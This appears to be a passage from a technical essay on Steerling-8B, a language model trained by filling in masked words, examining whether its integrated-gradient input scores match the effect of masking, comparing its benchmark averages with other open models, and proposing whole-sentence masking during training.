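Agreement can still fail when several pieces of text are missing, even when the masks are familiar. In the triage note with redundant evidence, each of the two sentences has a removal score of 0, so adding the scores would wrongly predict that removing both changes nothing.

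Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked words, with the share of masked words varying from low to high. Most language models learn to predict the next word from complete text, so they never learn how to handle blanks. Its developers also masked words in users' prompts during instruction training so that the model would stay used to such gaps.

However, Steerling-8B calculates its input scores with integrated gradients rather than by removing words. This method adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from the mask's vector to the word's vector. Training uses either a mask or a word, never a blend of the two, so only the ends of the path clearly match what the model was trained on, although Madsen and colleagues say it was trained on the states along the path. Their four measures of interpretability, which generally improved as models grew, all assess a separate component that represents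 concepts. None tests whether the input scores predict the effect of masking a word.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six older open models of similar size. After instruction training it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9% to 55.4% for five such models. Its average was about 11% below the other models' average before instruction training and 26% below it afterwards.

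We can't attribute the whole gap to masking, because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. One of them, LLaDA 8B, also learned by filling in masked words, and it averaged 61.8% before instruction training, slightly above Llama 3 8B's 60.0%. But very heavy masking seems harmful. Steerling-8B scored 28.0% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when the team continued training it with about 80% of words masked, compared with 41.6% when masking rates were spread evenly from low to high.

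Leave-one-sentence-out scores need much less masking than this, but of a different kind. Steerling-8B's training masks words at random, so it rarely produces a document in which one whole sentence is masked and nothing else is. To get valid sentence scores, a developer could mask one whole sentence per document during training, which would match the inputs used for scoring and leave the model plenty of text to learn from.
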